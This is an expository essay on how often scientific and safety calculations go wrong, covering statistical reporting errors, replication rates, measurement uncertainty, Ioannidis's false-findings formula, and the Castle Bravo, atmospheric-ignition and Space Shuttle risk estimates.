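Statcheck also raises false alarms. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data break a test's assumptions, often apply a correction that raises the p-value. Statcheck doesn't account for the correction and flags the result, while it passes papers that needed the correction but didn't apply it. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt discovered this when the program's reports on two of his own papers appeared on PubPeer. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he counted five real errors and 30 false alarms in the two reports.

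Schmidt later used the developers' validation data to estimate how accurate the program is. In 1,120 tests, it had flagged 29 real mismatches and 19 correct results, and had missed about 27 mismatches. About 60% of its flags were therefore right. If the same were true in the large study, about 6% of that study's p-values would be correctly flagged mismatches, instead of 9.7%. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, found that the program also skips a result if the author separates the numbers with a semicolon instead of a comma, and that it treats many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square tests.

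The dispute matters less for mismatches that change significance. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier hand check of 49 papers. The hand check found mismatches in 4.3% of results and statcheck in 7.2%, but the rates for mismatches that changed significance were 0.9% and 1.0%. Each of the last two rates is based on ten cases or fewer, but both are consistent with the other studies, most of which found a rate of around 1%.

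Other consistency checks have found errors in a large share of papers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing, about 30% of which reported inconsistent performance scores. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* cites a close reading of 100 clinical trials, in which 42 of the 50 retracted trials had mathematical or factual discrepancies, as did 24 of the 50 unretracted trials.

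### Spreadsheets and code

Errors in spreadsheets and computer code are harder to find because most readers never see either. Ord and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Raymond Panko for the finding that about 88% of spreadsheets in real use contained errors. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors mattered, but some do. For example, a spreadsheet error that left out data affected a well-known 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on government debt and economic growth.

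A single bug can also ruin several papers. Protein molecules have a handedness, like gloves, so a protein's mirror image is a different molecule. Ord and colleagues describe a data-processing mistake that reversed the handedness of the molecules in five high-profile papers on protein structure, all later retracted. They also mention a search routine in the standard Java library that had a bug for nine years before anyone noticed, because it failed only on very large lists. Risk analysts often need programs to handle extreme cases, and testing on ordinary cases gives little assurance that they will.

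The newest large audit of research code covers 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. An early report on the project, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. The final version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (*Nature*, April 2026), reports that independent teams could reproduce the published results from the original data and code 85% of the time. In the other cases, code or data was missing, the code did not run, or it gave different results.

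These rates are probably better than those for social science as a whole, because all the journals in the audit require authors to share their data and code, and most employ an editor to check that the code works before publication.

### How small error rates add up

A long calculation can easily go wrong even if each step is reliable. If a step has a chance e of containing an error, it is correct with probability 1 − e. If the steps are independent, all n of them are correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

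1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A calculation with 30 steps, the length of a collider safety analysis discussed later, has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error if the error rate is one in 10,000 per step, and a 26% chance if the rate is one in 100.

Ord and colleagues used hospital data to look for a realistic value of e, the error rate per simple calculation, because hospital staff have strong reasons to get doses right. Studies of drug charts suggest that about 1–2% of doses are wrong. People who estimate risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They suggest a rate of about one error in 1,000 calculations, which gives about a 3% chance of at least one error in 30 steps. That rate is an educated guess, which the hospital figures support only indirectly.

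The formula also makes Panko's 88% less surprising. A spreadsheet with 211 formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

Real errors, however, are not independent. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, statcheck could read an average of 23.4 results per article, and on average 9.0% of the results in an article were mismatches. The formula predicts that 89% of the articles would have at least one mismatch, but Nuijten and colleagues found that only 57.6% did. Part of the gap arises because some articles have many more results than others, but mismatches also cluster. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article in which all 15 chi-square tests were mismatches, perhaps because its authors gave the wrong degrees of freedom throughout.

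If each of 30 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do.

The formula also treats every error as fatal, so e should be the chance of an error big enough to change the conclusion. In the psychology journals, only about one mismatch in seven affected whether a result was statistically significant.

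Cross-checks lower e, the error rate per step. If somebody checks every step and catches 90% of the errors, e falls from 1% to 0.1% and the overall chance of an error falls from 26% to 3%. A second check that also catches 90% would lower the overall chance to 0.3%, but only if the errors that survived the first check are no harder to find than the rest. Two people working from the same spreadsheet will both miss a wrong number entered years ago.

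People also check some results more carefully than others. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave a data task to 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then estimated the effect of a similar programme from a dataset in which 99 marked a missing score. The programme had almost no effect. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s would find either a benefit, as the earlier trials suggested, or harm, depending on which version of the data they were randomly given. They were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the unexpected finding of harm.

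A team that expects a risk to be tiny will probably be quicker to find mistakes that make it look large than mistakes that make it look small, so the errors left in its report would tend to understate the danger. The psychology data show a similar pattern. Of the results reported as significant, 1.56% were actually not significant, while 0.97% of those reported as not significant actually were. Researchers usually hope for significant results, so they may be slower to notice errors that produce them, but deliberate rounding and journals' preference for such results could also explain the difference.

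### What an error margin promises

Scientists can do every calculation correctly and still be much further from the truth than they think. A physicist who reports a length as 100 ± 3 millimetres usually means that 3 millimetres is the *standard uncertainty*, or one sigma, which is the typical size of the error they expect. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the true value should be within one sigma of the reported value about 68% of the time, within two sigma about 95% of the time, and more than five sigma away only about once in 1.75 million measurements.

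A later, much more precise measurement can test this promise, because it can stand in for the true value. If a better instrument gives the length as 112.0 ± 0.1 millimetres, the first measurement was off by four sigma. When two measurements have similar precision, the test is their difference divided by their combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). For example, 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so they disagree by two sigma.

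In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old values of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later and better ones. They found that physicists had consistently stated error margins that were too narrow. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) describes a correction that Alexander Shlyakhter proposed in 1994, which treats the stated uncertainty as uncertain itself. If the true spread of errors varies widely around the stated one, the probability of an error falls only exponentially with its size, much more slowly than under the normal curve. An exponential curve puts 0.7% of errors beyond five sigma, about 12,000 times as many as the normal curve does.

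A few error margins that are too narrow can make large misses much more common. Suppose nine measurements in ten have the right margin, and the tenth has a true spread three times as large as stated. For the tenth, five stated sigma is only 1.67 true sigma, and a miss larger than that happens almost 10% of the time. Overall, about 1% of measurements miss by more than five stated sigma, and practically all of those misses come from the bad margins. Similarly, when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is wrong sets a floor on how low the risk estimate can go.

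### How often careful measurements miss

Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The share of disagreements above each size was:

| Measurements | Over 2 sigma | Over 3 sigma | Over 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
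| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

In medicine, disagreements of more than two sigma were about four times as common as the normal curve predicts, and those of more than five sigma were 35,000 times as common. Doubling every stated uncertainty in particle physics would not have solved the problem, because 0.4% of disagreements would still have exceeded five sigma, about 7,000 times what the normal curve predicts.

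Bailey considered several explanations and ruled out most of them. The laboratory comparisons had the most large misses even though 93% of them were less than 16 years old, so old and crude methods don't explain the large misses. Selective publication can't be the main cause either, because if errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false five-sigma result they published.

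When researchers did find the cause of a discrepancy, it was usually something nobody had thought to include in the error margin. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about a piece of equipment. A US laboratory published inconsistent half-lives because a ring that held its samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. A calculation mistake can have the same effect. The recommended value of the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 sigma between 2006 and 2010 because of an error in a long theoretical calculation.

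Researchers guard against such problems by changing an experiment's conditions and seeing whether the result changes. Bailey argues that these checks are rarely independent, since they share people, equipment and theory. In his model, more independent checks make large misses rarer, and he infers from the misses he observed that the number of independent checks is usually small. The best results came from six leading national laboratories that share methods and regularly compare their physical standards. Bailey puts the rate of five-sigma misses for work of that quality at about 0.1%, still over a thousand times the rate a normal distribution predicts. The same laboratories did much worse when they measured chemicals in samples of food and sediment.

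This record applies directly to risk estimates that rely on the tail of a normal curve. Suppose engineers calculate that a vessel will burst only if the pressure exceeds their estimate by five sigma. Under a normal curve, the chance of that is one in 3.5 million. If their error margins are as good as those in particle physics, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the chance is about 1.2%. With margins as good as those of the best laboratories, it is about one in 2,000. Physical limits on the pressure could make the true chance lower, but the engineers would have to argue for those limits separately.

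Bailey's figures may also understate how often measurements miss the true value, because they count only disagreements between results. If every laboratory makes the same mistake, the results agree even though they are wrong. Physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations make results more alike. Physical constants are at least measured again, whereas an estimated probability of a catastrophe that has never happened may never be tested in a comparable way.

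## Published findings that fail when repeated

Physicists remeasure physical constants repeatedly, but in most other fields a published finding may never be tested again. Since about 2011, large groups of researchers have repeated batches of published studies to see how many of the findings they can reproduce.

Repeating a study can mean three things. A finding is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. It is *replicable* if a study with new data gives a similar result. A typing mistake can make a result irreproducible, and a result that depends on one debatable choice isn't robust. A result that was a fluke of the original sample can be reproducible and robust but disappear in new data. These definitions follow the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases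 New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It summarises SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018.

### The same data, analysed again

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the reproducibility part of SCORE. The team looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that authors had made the data available for only 144 (24%). They tested 143 papers, including some with datasets they rebuilt from other sources. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 53.6% of the tested papers and at least approximately for 73.5%, counting effects within 15% and p-values within 0.05 as approximate matches.

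The papers that passed the looser test make up 73.5% of those tested but only 17.5% of the original 600. Neither figure gives an error rate, because a result can be correct even if its data are lost, and people can make mistakes when they rebuild a dataset. When the team had the authors' data and code, 77% of papers matched exactly and 91% at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the data, those rates fell to 11% and 38%.

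A reproducible result may still depend on the analyst's choices, such as which outliers to leave out. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts separately reanalyse the data behind it, using whatever methods they thought best. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts agreed much less about the size of the effects. Only 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57% came within 0.2.

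*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the audit of 110 papers described earlier, reproduced 85% of published results and also tested their robustness. When teams changed the analysis, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The rate was 78% when they changed how they measured the supposed cause, and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. Teams with more coding experience found results less robust, so 72% may be too high. But the median effect hardly changed, and only three papers lost all their significant results.

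### New data

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best-known replication project. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, usually choosing the last experiment in an article. They used the original materials when they could get them and asked the original authors to review their plans. Of the 97 studies that had reported an effect, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. About 89 would have done so if all the effects had been real and as large as reported. On average, the effects found in the repeats were half the size of the originals.

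That 36% depends on what counts as success. The teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect was inside the replication's 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the new data). When the project pooled the old and new data, 68% of the effects were significant. Pooling makes success more likely, because it includes an original result that the journal may have accepted only because it was significant. The success rate also varied by subject, with 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology.

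Economics seemed to do better. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments and got a significant effect in the same direction for 11 (61%). Effects averaged 66% of their original size. Four other criteria for replication gave rates between 67% and 78%. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), Camerer called three of the seven failures near misses, with large effects that fell short of significance. With only 18 experiments, the long-run rate could be from about 36% to 83%. In a second project, published in 2018, Camerer's group repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and again got a significant effect in the same direction for 13 (62%).

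In laboratory biology, even attempting a replication can be hard. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for just four of the 193 experiments.

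The project's results, in Errington, Mathur and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), depend more on the criterion for success than those of any other project here. For positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers, 79% of replications went in the same direction, though half would do so by chance if none of the effects were real. Only 43% were also statistically significant, compared with an expected 87%. The original effect was inside the replication's confidence interval in 18% of cases, and the replication's effect was at least as large as the original in 3%. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. On a combined measure that required success by at least three of five criteria, 80% of original findings of no effect replicated, compared with 40% of positive ones.

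The drug companies Amgen and Bayer had earlier reported lower success rates, of 11% and 25%, but they released almost no details of what they had tested. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in which dozens of laboratories repeated biomedical experiments by Brazilian groups, reported in 2025 that fewer than half succeeded, whichever of its criteria was used.

SCORE's *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest replication study so far, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, 49% of papers and 55% of individual claims replicated. For about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result with a pattern that contradicted the original. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Economics papers replicated 42.5% of the time and psychology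 papers 49%, so the apparent advantage of economics in the earlier projects may have been due to chance or to the choice of experiments.

| Project | Findings repeated | Significant in the same direction | Range across all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 studies | 36% | 36–68% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 studies | 61% | 61–78% |
| Errington and colleagues | about 100 effects | 43% | 3–79% |
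| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers | 49% | 29–75% |

Replication rates depend more on the criterion for success than on the field. The lowest rates come from testing whether the original effect was the right size, and the highest come mostly from pooling old and new data or checking only the effect's direction. The audit of economics and political science papers found a higher rate than any of these, 87%, when its teams added new data. But the new data often came from later rounds of the same survey, which is an easier test than a new experiment.

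### Ioannidis's formula

Ten years before the psychology project reported, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis 2005) argued that one should expect a high failure rate. The argument uses three quantities. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. Power, written 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The threshold α, usually 0.05, is the chance that a study of a non-existent effect gives a significant result.

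For every false hypothesis, a field tests R true ones. The true ones produce (1 − β)R significant findings and the false one produces α. The share of significant findings that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, so the ratio of true to false hypotheses (R) is 0.25. With 50% power, its studies detect 100 of the true effects. With a significance threshold of 0.05, they also report 40 of the 800 false hypotheses as true. Of the 140 positive findings, 100 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 71%. If only 20 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the studies would produce 10 true findings and 49 false ones, and the PPV would be 17%.

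Ioannidis then added bias, which covers anything that turns a negative result into a reported positive one, such as trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked. If this happens to 10% of the results that would otherwise have been negative, the first field reports 110 true findings and 116 false ones, and its PPV falls from 71% to 49%. Using values he considered realistic, Ioannidis estimated that about 85% of the findings from large, well-run clinical trials are true. His estimate was about 20% for well-powered exploratory studies of disease risk, and far lower for searches through thousands of genes.

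Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more findings are false than many people suspect, but said that the proof was partly circular because the only kinds of study with a PPV above 50% were those Ioannidis had given at least a 50% chance of being right beforehand. They also objected that the model treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and that in the model even a 10% bias removes most of a study's value as evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also thought that the PPV would be below 50% for most small or non-randomised studies even without bias.

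The formula is elementary probability, and neither side disputed it. Whether *most* findings are false depends on R and the amount of bias, which Ioannidis had to guess. Others have since tried to estimate the share of false findings from published p-values. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013) used the abstracts of 77,430 papers from five leading medical journals and estimated 14%. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, estimated 13% for trials in top journals, though they found clear evidence that selective publication had inflated the effects. Their estimate is close to the 15% implied by Ioannidis's figure for good trials, so the disagreement is mostly about the rest of the literature.

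*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains another difficulty, which is that the model treats every hypothesis as either true or false. If a drug lowers blood pressure by a tenth as much as a paper reported, the hypothesis that it works is true, but the paper would still badly mislead a patient who relied on it.

### Why a failed replication doesn't settle the matter

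In the same invented field, one failed replication can be weak evidence that a finding is false. Suppose other researchers repeat all 140 positive findings, again with 50% power. Fifty of the 100 true findings fail, and so do 38 of the 40 false ones, so 57% of the failures are true findings. With 95% power, only five true findings would fail, and about 12% of the failures would be true findings. A successful replication is much more informative. Even with 50% power, 50 true findings and two false ones would succeed, which raises the chance that a finding is true from 71% to 96%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this point in reply to Ioannidis.

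Replication projects use large samples to avoid missing real effects. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the size originally reported, but reported effects tend to be too large. Suppose a treatment really raises scores by 10 points, and a small study measures this with a standard error of 10. The estimate has to be above 19.6 to count as a significant benefit, so any paper that reports one will give at least about double the real effect. A replication designed to detect 20 points can easily miss the real 10.

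This makes it hard to infer the share of true findings from a replication rate. The psychology project had an average power of 92% if the original studies reported the right effect sizes. On that assumption, its 36% success rate implies that a little over a third of the findings were true. If its real power was only 60% because the original effects were exaggerated, the share rises to nearly 60%.

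A replication can also differ from the original in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American voters that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurred. The new team can make mistakes too. A successful replication doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right, since both studies may use the same faulty measure.

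### What applies to reasoning about an unobserved event

Most replication failures probably come from noisy data and selective publication. A researcher who makes no reasoning errors can still report a false effect, because one in 20 tests of a non-existent effect will be significant at the conventional threshold. Journals publish mainly the significant results. In a sample of 200 SCORE papers, 90% of the claims were significant. In the economics and political science audit, published test statistics clustered just above the significance threshold, and the clustering disappeared when other teams redid the analyses.

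Half of social science papers fail to replicate, and that rate applies to any premise a risk argument takes from a single study of that kind. If a risk estimate needs three such findings, each with an independent 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 22%. It would be a mistake, though, to set P(¬A), the chance that the argument itself is flawed, at 50% on this basis, because an argument about a catastrophe that has never happened usually has no sample that could be misleading by chance.

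The tests that use the same data are more relevant, because they leave out sampling noise. In the terms used by Ord and colleagues, reproducibility is mainly a check on calculations. Miske and colleagues couldn't reproduce 9% of papers even approximately with the authors' own data and code, which is a rough guide to how often calculations go wrong or authors describe them badly. Robustness is closer to a check on the model. About a quarter of competent reanalyses reached a different conclusion from the original, and someone estimating an unobserved risk usually has more freedom in choosing a model than these analysts did. That is a good reason to have several teams model the same risk separately before trusting one team's figure. But the quarter isn't an estimate of P(¬A) either, since most of the analyses that differed were inconclusive or found no effect, and the original may have been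 right.

Selective reporting can also affect an argument that uses no new data. An analyst who tries ten models of a disaster and writes up only the most striking one has the same problem as a psychologist who reports only the experiment that worked. Readers can't correct for it unless they know about the other nine models.

Readers can judge which findings are more likely to replicate instead of applying one rate to all of them. In SCORE, groups of people predicted which claims would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy by the best measures, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. But passing one kind of check was only weakly related to passing another, so a risk report with correct arithmetic may still rest on a fragile model.

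## Wrong safety calculations for weapons, reactors and spacecraft

A report on a possible catastrophe is more like an engineer's safety calculation than a psychology experiment. Before a bomb test, a rocket launch or the opening of a reactor, someone estimates how large or how likely an accident could be, and other people act on the answer. Some of these calculations were badly wrong, and people discovered the errors only after an explosion or a meltdown.

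### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific. The safe distance for ships and islanders depended on the bomb's yield (the energy of the explosion, expressed as a weight of TNT), so the designers had to predict it. Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

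Fallout from Bravo spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Bravo the greatest single radiological disaster in American history. The wind forecast was also wrong, which made things worse. According to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*, meteorologists had expected high-altitude winds to blow the fallout away.

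The usual explanation for the high yield is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which the bomb has to make as it explodes. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the rarer form of lithium, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. The designers supposedly expected lithium-7, the more common form, to do nothing. But if the neutron is fast enough, lithium-7 also breaks up, into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues blamed this omission, though they loosely describe the reaction as a "decay", when lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only if something hits it.

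Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. When physicists at Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory got a similar result with its own codes. The lithium-7 reaction is real, and physicists did know little about it in 1954. An estimate of how readily it happens, published on the day of the test, was less than a sixth of the one Los Alamos had by July, partly because it covered only one way the reaction can go. But Bates and Chadwick suspect the designers made some other mistake, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think nobody may ever know the real reason.

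They have published this conclusion without the simulations behind it, so outsiders can't check it. Even so, results from two separate sets of codes are better evidence than a story that people at Los Alamos repeated for decades without testing. The model is still the most likely source of the error, but nobody can now say with confidence whether the theory, the model or the calculation was at fault.

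According to the hobby site Sonicbomb, two of the six devices tested in Bravo's series gave more than twice their predicted yields, and another, Koon, gave far less than predicted. So at least half of the predictions were badly wrong. Six tests of a new kind of fuel are a small sample, but they include the successes as well as the failures.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The same community of physicists had earlier considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Edward Teller raised the question with a small group at Berkeley in 1942. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and turn into carbon and oxygen, which releases energy. If the heat set off more collisions, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

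Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did his own calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. In a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said that Teller's calculation relied on unjustified assumptions.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a full analysis, the report LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test. Wellerstein wrote in a later post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he isn't sure the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which Wellerstein has not seen.

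LA-602 compares how fast fusing nitrogen releases energy with how fast the hot air loses it. The reaction can spread only if the release is faster. Electrons cause most of the loss by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the three physicists didn't know a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, in their most pessimistic version they assumed nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch.

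Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and it fell as the air got hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* gives their lowest value as about 1.6, which they called disquieting. They added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to the temperature that gave this value. In such a large volume of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy to passing light, so the real safety factor would be higher.

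The safety factor of 1.6 is smaller than the error in the Bravo prediction, where the actual yield was about twice the predicted one. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger, so an error in one of their inputs would probably have made the true margin larger. A mistake in their model was the bigger worry, as they acknowledged. They wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going, and that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

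The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, had raised a similar doubt a few months earlier, before a planned underwater test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but doubted anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory." He was worried about P(¬A), the chance that the argument for safety was flawed.

People often quote a probability of three in a million for this catastrophe. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975. Bethe replied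 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities".

Bethe was probably right about the figure. LA-602 compares energy gains with losses, which doesn't produce a probability, and it would be a strange coincidence if a calculated probability had fallen just below Compton's limit. The figure has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck printed. But "impossible" was also the conclusion of an argument, and that argument was new in 1942. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller overstated this to make his hydrogen bomb sound safer.

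Later work supported the conclusion. Bethe said that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but that this turned out to be very difficult. If physicists struggle to start such a reaction on purpose in the best available fuel, they are unlikely to start one by accident in air. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

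### One right and one wrong

Toby Ord compares the two cases in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In a comment on Bayesian Investor's 2020 review of the book, a reader explains that Ord's main concern is model error. The physicists who correctly concluded that the air would not ignite also concluded that lithium-7 would not react, and Bravo proved them wrong. Bates and Chadwick's finding weakens this comparison but doesn't refute it, because physicists underestimated both lithium-7's reactivity and Bravo's yield, even if the first mistake didn't cause the second.

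One failure in two calculations suggests an error rate of 50%, with the usual 95% interval running from about 1% to 99%. Even that interval overstates what can be learned from the pair, because it assumes the two cases were drawn at random. If physicists had made 1,000 thermonuclear calculations and got one wrong, a writer could still pair the famous failure with a famous success and get 50%. The pair does show that this group of experts could make a serious mistake in this field, so nobody should have put P(¬A) for the ignition argument anywhere near one in a billion. But two cases chosen this way aren't enough to determine whether the right value was 1% or 30%.

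### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle gives a better test, because people put a number on the risk and NASA then flew 135 missions. The first loss came on the 25th flight, in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a seal in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets and all seven crew members died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

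In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Two losses in 135 flights is a loss rate of about 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' figure is well inside that range. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The managers hadn't counted failures to get their number. A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed these figures because the rockets had carried no crew. On a flight with people aboard, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0."

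They had also misread a warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Experimenters had to cut a seal a full radius deep before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data without an understanding of the cause, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

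The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore doesn't fit into the division between theory, model and calculation. It didn't come from an argument, so we can learn little from it about how often careful arguments fail. GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, records that the National Research Council later told NASA to rely less on qualitative judgement and more on probabilistic risk assessment. This method computes the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the sequences of events that could lead to one.

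The engineers were not always right either. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The engines caused neither of the two shuttle disasters, which is some evidence against the consultant's estimate. But even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there would have been a 26% chance of no engine disaster in 135 flights.

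*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used NASA's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of experience, to recalculate the danger at each stage of the programme. collectSPACE gives the results as a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for those flights. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights, while Hamlin's figures imply an average of 2.6 losses. If those figures were right, the chance of losing at most one would have been about 25%, so they are believable but could be somewhat high. Big Think argues that NASA was also lucky after *Challenger*, citing an incident on the second flight after launches resumed.

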